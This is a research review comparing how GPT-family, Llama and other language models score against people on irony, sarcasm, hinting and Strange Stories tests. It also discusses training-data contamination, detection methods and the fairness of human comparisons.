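Two studies gave irony questions to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and got opposite results. Yakura found that GPT-4 answered only one of the MSST's five sarcasm questions correctly. Strachan and colleagues found that it recognised ironic remarks slightly better than adults did. Researchers have given some of the newer models that replaced GPT-4 other stories of the kind used in clinical tests. The models mostly did well, but few of those stories contain irony.

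### GPT-4 on the MSST

Yakura published the study in 2023 and revised it in July 2024. It covers six models: Dolly 2.0, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Metaphor scores rose with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Dolly and the smallest Llama 2 each got one of the five metaphor questions right, the two larger Llama 2 models got two and three, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got four each. The comparison group of 199 schoolchildren aged eight to ten averaged 4.1.

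Sarcasm scores did not rise with model size. No model got more than one question right, and the middle-sized Llama 2 got none. The schoolchildren averaged 3.3 and the Asperger group 1.8, both higher than any model. On the garden question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered that the old lady thinks the garden is "lovely", and none of the six models chose "messy".

Random guessing would get one answer in five right on average, so the sarcasm scores are no evidence that any of these models understood the stories. They are also weak evidence of differences between the models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got one question right, but GPT-3.5 and two of the Llama 2 models answered question 6 correctly, while GPT-4 answered question 2 correctly. Yakura ran no statistical tests, which would have shown little with only one correct answer per model.

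Yakura compares this combination of good metaphor and poor sarcasm comprehension with the profile commentators associate with Asperger syndrome. GPT-4 scored three points lower on sarcasm than on metaphor, but the children with Asperger syndrome averaged only 0.8 of a point lower, so their scores don't support the comparison very well. Yakura also warns that a model's behaviour may not mirror anything in human neurology.

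The paper offers two explanations for the low scores. Training on huge amounts of text may build linguistic skill without the emotional understanding that sarcasm requires. Alternatively, the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid biased answers may discourage them from judging people's subjective opinions, such as what an old lady really thinks of a garden. Yakura did not test either explanation. The second would also apply to Strachan and colleagues' questions, but GPT-4 did well on those.

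### GPT-4 on twelve irony stories

Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April 2023 and LLaMA2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, that October and November. Their twelve irony items were comprehension checks from Au-Yeung and colleagues' eye-tracking study, not a clinical test. The items have no clinical norms, so Strachan and colleagues recruited 50 adults online for comparison.

In each chat the model read all twelve stories, some ending in an ironic remark and others in a sincere one, and answered whether the speaker believed the remark. The researchers cut every story off after the remark, which removed the closing sentence that had given the answer away in the newspaper story. They had to keep the rest of the context because it makes the remark ironic. A model could therefore still answer correctly by comparing the remark with the facts of the story.

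GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the human group (p = 0.040), and GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B scored significantly lower. The article labels the differences "Z", but the values look like differences in the proportion of correct answers. If so, GPT-3.5 typically got about two fewer of the twelve items right than people did (−0.17), and LLaMA2-70B about five fewer (−0.42). GPT-4's value was 0.00, which suggests that many people also got every item right and that GPT-4's advantage was small.

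The two weaker models made different kinds of errors. GPT-3.5 made no mistakes on sincere remarks but took some ironic ones literally. It made more errors early in a chat than later, perhaps because being asked repeatedly whether speakers meant what they said made the task clearer. LLaMA2-70B made errors on both ironic and sincere remarks, so it was poor at telling them apart.

### Can both results be right?

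The studies differ in so many ways that both could be accurate. Strachan and colleagues asked outright whether the speaker believed the remark, which is a strong clue that he or she might not have. The MSST asks what the old lady thinks of the garden and offers "lovely" as a wrong answer, which could attract a model that tends to repeat a story's wording.

Scoring also differed. Strachan and colleagues let the models answer in their own words. Both GPT models occasionally contradicted themselves, beginning an answer with "Yes" and then explaining that the speaker did not believe the remark. The researchers counted these answers as correct if the explanation showed that the model had recognised the irony. Such answers were rare, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for a good explanation if the model picks the wrong option.

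The two teams may not even have tested the same program. Strachan and colleagues call the GPT models "closed, evolving systems", because OpenAI changed them over time without changing the name. Finding the cause of the difference would require giving both sets of stories, in both formats, to one version of a model. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or an MSST score for any model later than GPT-4, which answered one question out of five correctly.

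A third study of GPT-4 suggests that scores depend heavily on which stories are used. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) report tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 run in November 2023. They used seven stories, two of them involving irony, from the Story Comprehension Test, which Channon and Crawford devised for people with brain lesions. As with the Strange Stories, the test-taker explains why a character said or did something, and a full explanation earns two points. The researchers ran each story ten times in English and ten times in German, so a model could earn up to 20 points per story in each language.

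| Model and language | Irony story (out of 20) | "Elaborated irony" story (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 20 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, German | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4, English | 10 | 20 |
| GPT-4, German | 20 | 20 |

GPT-4 had a perfect score on three of its four sets of answers. On the simpler story in English, though, it earned half the points, while the older GPT-3.5 earned all of them. GPT-3.5 would therefore seem to understand irony better if the models were tested on that story alone, and GPT-4 would if they were tested only on the other. All ten of GPT-4's English answers to the simpler story contained an expression of uncertainty such as "maybe", even though it had been instructed to choose the single most likely explanation.

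Across all seven stories, GPT-4 averaged 8.9 of 14 points in English and 12.3 in German. The 60 adults in an earlier study by the same research group averaged 64 percent, or about nine points. GPT-4's higher score in German is surprising because English makes up far more of the training data. The translation may have made some of the stories clearer, but the study does not establish the reason.

### Hints

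The Hinting Task has produced a similar disagreement. Strachan and colleagues used its ten original exchanges and six new ones. They made the test stricter by dropping the broader second hint that clinicians offer and marking each answer right or wrong. On the original exchanges, GPT-4 still scored higher than the 48 people who took the test, GPT-3.5 scored about the same as they did, and LLaMA2-70B scored lower.

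Brunet-Gouet and colleagues had found much lower scores, according to Holl-Etten and colleagues' summary. GPT-4 reached about 67 percent, close to the 69 percent that an earlier study had reported for people with schizophrenia and below the roughly 80 percent typical of people without the condition. GPT-3.5 scored only 40 to 45 percent at first, and 60 to 80 percent once it received extra cues or a direct question about what the character intended. GPT-3.5 usually offered several interpretations at once, often including the right one, so its score would depend partly on whether the marker accepts a list of possibilities.

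A high score on the Hinting Task can mislead, because every exchange in the original test ends in a hint, so a respondent who treats all remarks as requests loses no points. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reports that a version of GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-3.5, behaved this way. The paper's set of six tests, called EPITOME, includes one on indirect requests.

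In that test, a character remarks that it is cold in a room where the heater is broken. He is probably asking somebody to turn the heater on if he doesn't know it is broken, and more likely just complaining if he does. Human participants were less likely to interpret the remark as a request when the speaker knew about the obstacle. GPT-3 rated "yes, this is a request" as the more likely answer every time, so it was right in exactly half the cases. People were right in only a little over 60 percent, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Judged by accuracy alone, the model performed much like people, although it showed no reliable sensitivity to what the speaker knew, which the test was meant to measure.

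GPT-3 also had trouble with the word "some". A person who has looked at all three pizzas and says that some have cheese in the crust normally implies that not all of them do. If the person has checked only two, the listener cannot draw that conclusion. In a version of this test with exact numbers in place of "some", GPT-3 scored 45 percent and people scored 72 percent. Jones and colleagues concluded that the model did worst where it had to combine what a speaker knows with what the speaker says. To test what a model could learn from text alone, they chose one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's answers. Their results are therefore weak evidence about chatbots.

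### Strange Stories

Models have done best on the Strange Stories. Even the GPT-3 model in EPITOME scored 83 percent for explaining the characters' remarks, about the same as a group of students, who scored 86 percent. Jones and colleagues used all 24 of Happé's original passages, including the ones about sarcasm, and the markers did not know that some of the answers came from a computer. Among four related GPT-3 models, the smallest scored 18 percent and the largest 75 percent.

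The procedure gave GPT-3 some help, however. When GPT-3 had to explain why a character said something, its instructions already included the correct answer to Happé's first question, that the remark was not true. GPT-3 therefore did not have to notice that the remark was false. Jones and colleagues treated people somewhat similarly by discarding the 7 percent of human answers in which the participant got the first question wrong.

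Strachan and colleagues used eight published stories and four new ones. On the published stories, GPT-4 beat the 50 human participants by a clear margin, apparently about two points out of 16. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from people, and LLaMA2-70B scored lower. Attanasio and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 answered every question correctly on an Italian adaptation of the test. According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 84 percent on it and had trouble with persuasion and double bluff.

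These scores are evidence about mentalizing in stories, but only partly about irony. Strachan and colleagues say their selection covers misdirection, manipulation, lying and misunderstanding, and they do not list sarcasm. Several different sets of passages are called "Strange Stories", so a model may score highly on one without interpreting any ironic remarks.

*Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the models depend on the way a story is written. The original stories repeat their most important clues and often spell out what a character is thinking. In one, soldiers ask a captured enemy where his army's tanks are. The text explains that the soldiers know he will want to save his army and will certainly lie, and that he is very clever. He truthfully says that the tanks are in the mountains, hoping that the soldiers will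 look by the sea instead.

The researchers removed such hints to make a reduced version of each story. In another version, they kept the hints and added irrelevant facts, for example that the prisoner had suffered a serious concussion. Answers earned two points for recognising the double bluff, one for mentioning only the prisoner's wish to save the tanks, and none for "he was scared".

The set included eight stories about mental states, as well as stories about physical events, real animals and invented animals. Five models answered every version five times: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (a 2024 successor to GPT-4), and the much smaller Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3. The human group was 30 Hungarian university students with advanced English, who each read only one version of the stories.

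Only GPT-4o matched the students overall. GPT-4o and the students each averaged at least 1.84 of 2 points on every type of story except the ones about invented animals, where background knowledge is no help. The other four models scored well below the students and did worse on mental states than on physical events.

Removing the hints did not significantly affect the scores of the students or GPT-4o, but it lowered those of the other four models. Distracting facts lowered the scores of the students and every model except GPT-4o, and no model's scores dropped significantly more than the students'. Babarczy and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and the three small models are more vulnerable than people to missing hints. Their comparison supports this only for the small models, because GPT-3.5's drop did not differ significantly from the students' (p = 0.136).

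GPT-4o's stability is evidence that it didn't succeed only because the original stories spell everything out. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind in particular, because the analysis of missing hints and distractions combined all four types of story. Coping with a missing clue about a burglar alarm shows that a model can draw inferences from a text, but not necessarily inferences about anyone's beliefs.

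### GPT-4o as an examiner

Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for autism*, instead used GPT-4o to mark people's answers. They built a game for autistic people and others who want to improve their social skills, in which animated characters act out short scenes. In the ironic scene, Melissa finds an employee watching a film and tells him that he is "working particularly hard today". Other scenes contain a faux pas, a hint or a white lie, and each of the four has a counterpart in which the characters mean what they say and nobody blunders. Twenty-one players finished the game, and four psychologists also marked their answers.

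The scores GPT-4o gave to players' answers did not differ significantly from the psychologists' scores, either overall (p = 0.75) or for irony (p = 0.14). GPT-4o was judging whether those answers were good enough, not taking the test itself. Its instructions included the scoring guidelines and the type of each task, so it did not have to work out that Melissa was being ironic.

The evidence that GPT-4o marked the answers well is also limited. The statistical test compared the overall spread of its marks with that of the psychologists' marks, but did not measure whether they agreed about individual answers. The players found most of the questions easy, and when nearly every answer is correct, an examiner who marks everything right will produce scores much like an expert's. Poglitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may have been too easy and that the sample was small.

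### A broader pragmatic profile

In one of the earliest studies, *THE PRAGMATIC PROFILE OF CHATGPT*, Barattieri Di San Pietro, Frau and colleagues (2023) used a battery of language tasks to test the general pragmatic skills of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The battery was very probably APACS, which team member Valentina Bambini had helped develop. Its developers had tested it on 119 healthy people, according to *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025).

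ChatGPT's results were mostly similar to people's, but it had difficulty with humour, inferences from a text, metaphors about physical qualities, and giving the right amount of information (Grice's maxim of quantity). The researchers suggested that a model can learn part of pragmatic competence from patterns in language, but that ChatGPT still could not make some of the inferences that depend on the situation or on thinking about other people's thoughts.

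APACS has no irony task, so this profile neither supports nor contradicts Yakura's result. But the weakness with physical metaphors fits poorly with the idea that a model has mastered metaphor and fails only at sarcasm.

### How current are the scores?

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the most recent models tested on anything similar. It contains more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, based on 46 kinds of psychological task, including the Strange Stories and the faux pas test. The researchers gave it to 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both released in 2025. On non-literal language, most scores fell between 80 and 95 percent. Across all tasks, the Llama 2 models averaged about 45 to 55 percent and the best models more than 80 percent.

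The new models still made surprising mistakes. GPT-5.1 was right 96 percent of the time about emotions that a character hides, but only 62 percent of the time about whether someone knows about a thing they have or haven't seen. Young children usually master this second task. High scores on non-literal language therefore do not guarantee high scores on simpler questions about what people know.

CogToM does not show how these models would do on the clinical instruments, because its questions are new and its format is different. GPT-5.1 also generated most of its stories and questions from the researchers' examples. Trained annotators then answered the questions, and where their answers differed from GPT-5.1's, the researchers revised or discarded the item. This was a sensible way to remove bad questions, but it probably also removed some that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong. GPT-5.1's score may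 therefore be too high, though that would not explain why unrelated models did well.

| Study | Test | Model | Result | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Strange Stories, 24 stories | GPT-3 | 83% | 86%, students |
| Yakura | MSST, sarcasm half | GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 3.3 of 5, children aged 8–10 |
| Strachan and colleagues | 12 irony items from a reading study | GPT-4 | Above people | 50 adults |
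| Strachan and colleagues | Hinting Task | GPT-4 | Above people | 48 adults |
| Strachan and colleagues | Strange Stories, 8 stories | GPT-4 | Above people | 50 adults |
| Holl-Etten and colleagues | Story Comprehension Test, 7 stories | GPT-4 | 8.9 of 14 in English, 12.3 in German | About 9 of 14, adults |
| Babarczy and colleagues | Strange Stories and control stories, three versions | GPT-4o | Similar to people | 30 students |
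| Tong and colleagues | New questions on non-literal language | 22 models, up to GPT-5.1 | Mostly 80–95% | None beyond the annotators |

Every model in the table has at least one successor. GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama 2 family are several generations old, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are no longer OpenAI's strongest models. Published research has been slow to cover newer models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises what models can do on theory-of-mind tests, and its entry for the Strange Stories is still Strachan and colleagues' result for GPT-4, from April 2023.

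The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on the MSST, the Hinting Task or the original Strange Stories. They would probably do well, because scores rose from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and across the models in CogToM. This is only a guess for sarcasm on the MSST, because scores there did not rise between the smallest model and GPT-4.

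## Could the models have learned the answers in training?

Most of the tests that researchers have given to language models were published long before those models existed. The models' training data may therefore contain test items, their answers or close copies, a problem researchers call contamination. It mainly casts doubt on high scores, because a model that has learned the answers may look as if it understands the characters in a story.

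### Three kinds of contamination

The simplest form of contamination is a training text that contains the exact test item and its answer. Yakura, for example, prints the MSST's garden question and identifies "messy" as the correct option. A model trained on that page could reproduce the answer without working out anything about the old lady.

Training data can also contain discussions of the test, such as papers, textbooks and manuals that explain what it measures, how examiners score it and which mistakes are typical. In the version of the Strange Stories that Strachan and colleagues used, the marks depend partly on whether an explanation refers to mental states. A model could learn this criterion from a paper about scoring and get higher marks even on a story that wasn't in its training data.

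The third kind is familiarity with the story pattern. Novels, film scripts and online forums contain many scenes like the one in which somebody walks into a filthy kitchen and compliments the cook on how clean it is. A model can learn from these scenes that praise for something plainly bad usually means the opposite.

Rewording an item with new names, objects and sentences prevents a model from reciting a stored answer, but the test's purpose, scoring rules and plot stay the same. Light editing may not prevent even that. When Babarczy and colleagues deleted helpful hints from the Strange Stories, GPT-4o did as well as before. It may have inferred what was missing, but it could also have remembered the published version with the hints.

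Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for the first two kinds in 21 models, using four questionnaires about personality, values and morality. On average, the models filled in a missing keyword correctly 39 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time. The models were also nearly perfect at naming the trait each item measures. This is weaker evidence of contamination, because anyone who understands an item about being reserved can guess that it concerns extraversion.

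In another task, the models had to reconstruct an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number. Their reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real text, about the same as a plain definition of the trait (0.32). GPT-5 reached 0.56, so it had probably memorized many of the items. Larger models in the same family tended to have learned more about the questionnaires. Nobody appears to have run the same checks on story tests.

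The best evidence on the third kind comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a study of "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that share the logic of a test item but not its wording. Developers try to filter test items out of their training data, but most filters look for matching strings of text. No filter the researchers tried caught more than 6.5 percent of the semantic duplicates they had found.

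They then trained a model called Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, while accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28 percent. The model seemed to have improved at this type of problem but not at detective reasoning in general. However, its accuracy on the detective puzzles was close to chance both before and after training, so those puzzles might not have revealed a modest improvement.

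Training on rewritten logic puzzles hardly helped models with other logic puzzles, while training on rewritten programming tasks helped them even on a different programming test. None of this involved irony, but it shows that practice on similar problems can raise scores on problems a model has never seen.

It is debatable whether familiarity with a pattern should count as contamination. Children also learn about sarcasm by hearing a lot of it, and this isn't considered cheating. Such learning becomes a problem when a researcher treats a model's score as evidence of a general ability to understand minds, but the model has learned only how one kind of story usually ends.

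### New stories with the same logic

Strachan and colleagues tried to rule out memorised answers by adding four to six new items to the published ones for the Hinting Task, the Strange Stories and the faux pas test. The new items kept the logic of the old ones but changed the details. If a model did well on the published items only because it had memorised them, it should do worse on the new ones.

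| Test | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting Task | New items easier | No significant difference (0.91) | No significant difference (0.61) | New items easier |
| Strange Stories | No significant difference (0.22) | No significant difference (scores too uniform for a Bayes factor) | No significant difference (1.46) | No significant difference (0.46) |
| Faux pas | New items easier | No significant difference (0.77) | New items harder | No significant difference (0.43) |

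The numbers in brackets are Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, a value above 1 favours a difference between old and new items, and a value below 1 favours no difference. By a common convention, values between one third and 3 are too weak to decide between the two.

Only GPT-3.5's faux pas score showed the drop on new items that we would expect if a model had memorised the originals. Strachan and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains this, because GPT-3.5 also failed almost all of the original stories. It did better on just one of them, so most of the drop could come from that story. On the Hinting Task, LLaMA2-70B did better on the new items, most likely because they were easier, as people also found them.

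These results make it unlikely that GPT-4's high scores came entirely from remembered answers, since it would then have done very badly on the new items. They can't rule out that memory contributed something, because all six Bayes factors for the models fall between one third and 3, a range that gives only weak evidence either way. GPT-4's values of 0.91 and 0.77 mean that the data are almost as likely if there is a difference as if there isn't one. Only the human result for the Strange Stories, at 0.22, gives reasonable support for no difference.

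The old and new items also differed in difficulty. If the new items are easier, a model can lose the benefit of memory and still score as well as before. Comparing the change in a model's score with the change in people's scores would be more informative, but Strachan and colleagues tested the change in each group separately. On the Hinting Task, GPT-4's score apparently rose by about as much as people's did. This is mild evidence against memorisation, although GPT-4's rise was not statistically significant.

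Fifteen chats with the same model add less certainty than testing fifteen people would, because they are more like questioning one person fifteen times. The repetitions measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether another set of new stories would have given the same result. Each test had so few new items that one unusually easy or difficult story could change the outcome.

The new items also always came last, in the same chat as the originals, after the model had answered eight or ten questions of the same type. GPT-3.5 made fewer errors later in the irony test, so practice within a chat may improve scores. This could hide some of the drop in scores on new items that would occur if a model had memorised the originals.

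Strachan and colleagues themselves consider the control convincing only for the Hinting Task and the Strange Stories, which require the respondent to compose an explanation. They describe it as "of limited strength" for false-belief and faux pas tests, whose stories have a regular structure. For example, every faux pas story comes with a question about whether the speaker knew the crucial fact, and the correct answer is always "no". A model that always answers "no" would get full marks on this question for both the old stories and the new ones.

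One of the article's reviewers made a similar objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The reviewer wrote that the new false-belief stories still followed the old formula in which one character leaves and another moves an object. The reviewer compared the problem to testing multiplication. A child who correctly works out 241 times 3,728 can probably multiply, but a machine that has seen that problem and its answer 10,000 times may not be able to, so it must be tested on different problems. Strachan and colleagues agreed that such tests were important and added altered false-belief stories, but the reviewer still opposed publication.

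### Lightly changed and completely new stories

In 2023 van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues tested models on seven Strange Stories, one of them about sarcasm, in three versions. Their study forms a chapter of van Dijk's *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025). The first version was the original, the second changed only surface details such as names and objects, and the third was a completely new story about the same phenomenon. They asked every question separately, so that seeing the originals first could not help a model with the other versions.

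The researchers tested eleven models. Seven had been further trained to follow instructions, and the other four were base models without that training. For comparison, 37 children aged seven and eight took the Strange Stories and false-belief tests, and 36 children aged nine and ten took another test.

Rewriting the Strange Stories made almost no difference to the scores of the larger instruction-trained models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's scores were close to perfect throughout. The two smallest instruction-trained models, Flan-T5 and Falcon-instruct, scored much lower on the rewritten stories. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the larger models can interpret non-literal language in new situations. They suggest that the models learned to do this from the irony, jokes and misunderstandings in books and online forums.

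This is better evidence against memorised answers than Strachan and colleagues' comparison, because the third version shares little with the original. It is not evidence against familiarity with the pattern, and the researchers' own explanation is that the models had read many similar scenes. The children apparently took only the original stories, so it is unclear whether the new versions were equally difficult. Because the comparison of versions averages all seven stories, it does not show how well the models did on new sarcasm in particular.

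Rewriting had a much larger effect on the second-order false-belief test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the younger children on the original story, in which one character is mistaken about where another has gone to buy ice cream. On the completely new version, both models fell well below the children's average, which was only 23 percent of the maximum, possibly because the children had to type their explanations. The test seems to consist of a single story, so one confusing rewrite could have caused the drop. Even so, a model that succeeds on a rewritten Strange Story won't necessarily succeed on a rewritten false-belief story.

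The older children took a version of the Imposing Memory test that had never been published. The test has true-or-false questions about what one character thinks another character thinks, and so on through several levels. GPT-4 was the only model that did consistently well, and it beat the children on all but the simplest of these questions. GPT-4 could not have memorised this version, though earlier versions and papers about the test were available.

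### The unpublished irony items

Strachan and colleagues wrote no new irony items. They told the reviewers that their twelve irony stories were "not publicly available for online scraping" when they tested the models, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers from a published copy. GPT-4's high irony score is therefore harder to attribute to memorised answers than its score on the Strange Stories.

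At least one of the passages may have been in the training data, because published accounts of Au-Yeung and colleagues' eye-tracking study describe the one about John and Mary in the newspaper office. That passage had a comprehension question, so it was probably among the twelve. One familiar story could not explain a nearly perfect score on all twelve, but it could affect a comparison in which GPT-4 beat people only narrowly.

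Keeping the items unpublished also doesn't prevent the other two kinds of contamination. GPT-4 could have read a great deal about irony tests, and far more sarcasm. There is no second set of irony items to test whether its score depended on these particular stories.

Strachan and colleagues have since published the items on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research materials, in a spreadsheet that contains every story, every response and its score. This lets other researchers check the analysis, but it also means that later models may have been trained on the complete test with marked answers. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's training data includes the spreadsheet. If a model from 2026 got all twelve items right, the result would therefore be less informative than GPT-4's was in April 2023.

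### Does failure rule out contamination?

Yakura recognises that GPT-4 and the other models might have trained on the MSST, since its questions appear in a published paper. But Yakura argues that it would then be strange for the models to answer the metaphor questions well and the sarcasm questions badly. This pattern suggests the questions were unfamiliar.

The argument works fairly well for the sarcasm questions. A model that had memorised the answer to the garden question would not have chosen "lovely", so memorised answers can't have raised GPT-4's sarcasm score by much. It is weaker evidence on whether the MSST was in the training data, because models do not memorise everything they train on, and the data may have included a question without its answer.

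The argument also does not rule out contamination in the metaphor scores. The MSST includes some common metaphors, which could have appeared in thousands of training texts unrelated to the test. Metaphor scores rose with model size, which could mean that larger models understood metaphor better or that they remembered more. A model could therefore score well on metaphor and poorly on sarcasm whether or not the test itself was in its training data.

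Yakura adds that if the models had seen the test in training, their failure on sarcasm would be even more striking, because they would have had the chance to learn the answers. This is a reasonable comment on the low scores of 2023, but later high scores could still be misleading. Yakura has since posted all ten questions online with the study's code. A newer model that answers "messy" may have understood what the old lady meant, or it may have learned the answer from Yakura's paper.

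### Training away

Developers can also change a model after its release. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn about "training away", in which researchers show that a model fails certain items and the developer then updates it on those items so that it passes. The model looks more sophisticated but still solves problems in the same way. Hu et al. compare it to a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Adding the missing answer after each failure raises the machine's score, but the machine never learns to multiply.

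The worry applies particularly to closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's website or programming interface. Strachan and colleagues typed their items into ChatGPT's website, so OpenAI received the irony stories a year before the article appeared. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained a model on them, but researchers cannot check.

Writing new items solves the problem only once, because the developer receives them as soon as somebody uses them. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend openly accessible models that stay fixed after release. A researcher can then be sure that a test written after the model's release was not in its training data. Older tests such as the MSST could still be in that data.

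Models may have improved because their failures were trained away, but Hu and colleagues do not show that this has happened with any irony test. It would also not easily explain results like van Duijn and colleagues', in which models did equally well on stories the researchers had just written.

### Can anyone detect contamination?

Since 2025, researchers have published several new methods for working out whether a model has trained on a particular text. Most need the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which developers of commercial models rarely reveal. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. The model predicts selected words in a document twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with extracts from similar documents placed in front. The extracts usually help the model predict unfamiliar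 text, but with text from the training data they more often disrupt a continuation that the model has memorised.

The method worked well on eleven fairly small models whose training data is public, scoring 0.95 at separating collections of text the models had seen from ones they had not (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It did not work well on larger commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the results unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts they had probably seen did not score clearly higher than texts from 2026.

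Even with a method that worked on these models, it would be difficult to check whether a clinical test was in their training data, because the tests are so short. Lau and colleagues' method combines faint signals from about 100 documents per collection, whereas the MSST has ten questions and Strachan and colleagues' irony test has twelve. Methods that judge one text at a time perform close to chance. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes this partly to models usually being trained on each text only once, which leaves little trace of it. It also mentions earlier work in which some models recreated a test's questions when given only its name. If a model did this with the MSST, that would be strong evidence of contamination, but a failure would be only weak evidence that the test was absent from its training data.

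Newer models are even harder to check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that, for models that reason step by step before they answer, further training hides most of the signals that detection methods rely on. That training often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had no standard way to test detection methods for the reinforcement learning stage until the paper introduced one.

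The surest way to check is to search the training data, which is possible only when the developer publishes it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of Olmo 3's data and found exact copies of about half the questions in a well-known logic test, even though the developers had tried to remove test items. They looked for programming, logic and reasoning problems, not clinical stories. Anyone could search the same data for the stories about the old lady's garden or Ann and her mother, but the result would apply only to Olmo 3. GPT-4's training data remains secret.

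## Is the comparison with human scores fair?

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with adults who answered the same written questions a few months after the model did. Yakura compared it with scores that other researchers had collected from Japanese schoolchildren years earlier. Strachan and colleagues' method is reasonably fair as a comparison of answers, and Yakura's is much less so. Neither method shows that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person.

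### Changes to procedure and scoring

Strachan and colleagues dropped the second hint from the Hinting Task and cut the irony stories short for both people and models, so the changes themselves favoured neither group. But GPT-4's score can't be compared with the published norms for the Hinting Task, which include points people earned with the second hint.

The scoring rule can also change human scores. Under the original rule for the faux pas test, a respondent gets credit for a story only by answering all four questions about it correctly. Strachan and colleagues counted only the answer about what the speaker knew. When they applied the original rule as a check, human scores fell significantly. A sizeable minority said that nobody in the story had said anything wrong, because the speaker didn't know any better. These people understood the speaker's ignorance but took the question to be about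 blame. Under the original rule, people still scored above both GPT models and below LLaMA2-70B.

On the irony test, respondents whose answer contradicted their explanation still got the point if the explanation was right. This rule helped only those who gave an explanation. People could type as little as two characters, and anyone who typed only "yes" by mistake lost the point. Even a few such answers could matter, because GPT-4's lead over people was small.

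Each model also answered all the items of a test in one chat. In Nature Human Behaviour's review file, a reviewer asked why Strachan and colleagues did not use a new chat, and a new person, for every question. They replied that they wanted to keep the validated tests whole, so that each respondent faced everything the test was designed to cover.

The drawback is that people and models may gain different amounts from practice. Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 again with the irony stories in random order, and each further story multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.45. This second run contained only ironic remarks, so the correct answer was always that the speaker did not believe the remark, and GPT-3.5 may have started to repeat that answer. GPT-4 showed no effect of order. The researchers knew of no studies of such effects in people, and thought people were unlikely to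 learn how to solve these tests while taking them.

### What writing leaves out

In conversation, a flat voice, a raised eyebrow or a pause can reveal that a speaker is being sarcastic. Written tests remove these cues, and TASIT, which uses filmed scenes, shows how much can depend on them. The second part of TASIT has 15 scenes with four questions each, according to *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of tests for psychiatric and neurological patients.

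*Similar Theory of Mind Deficits in Community Dwelling Older Adults* distinguishes two kinds of sarcasm in these scenes. In "simple sarcasm", only the delivery differs from the sincere scenes. In "paradoxical sarcasm", the conversation makes no sense unless one of the speakers is being sarcastic. In a transcript, the simple sarcastic scenes would be identical to the sincere ones, but readers could still detect the sarcasm in the paradoxical scenes. Written irony tests resemble the paradoxical scenes because they rely on a clash between the remark and the story.

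No model appears to have a published TASIT score, but researchers have tested models on other recordings. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) uses 214 statements from four German satirical television programmes. Three people watched each clip with sound and decided whether it was sarcastic. Other people and the models judged the same statements from the transcript, the sound or the picture alone. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both missed sarcasm and false alarms, for the 155 statements on which all three viewers agreed. A perfect score is 100, and guessing earns about 50.

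| Material | People | Model | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 86.1 | Qwen3-8B | 87.8 |
| Sound only | 87.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.8 |
| Picture only | 68.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 |

The model matched people on transcripts but fell 21 points behind on sound. The comparison slightly favours people, because the correct answers are human judgments of the clips with sound. Difficulty with tone of voice may also not fully explain the gap. On the full set of statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67 from sound alone, 82 from the transcript alone and 87 from both, so the sound evidently helped when it also had the transcript.

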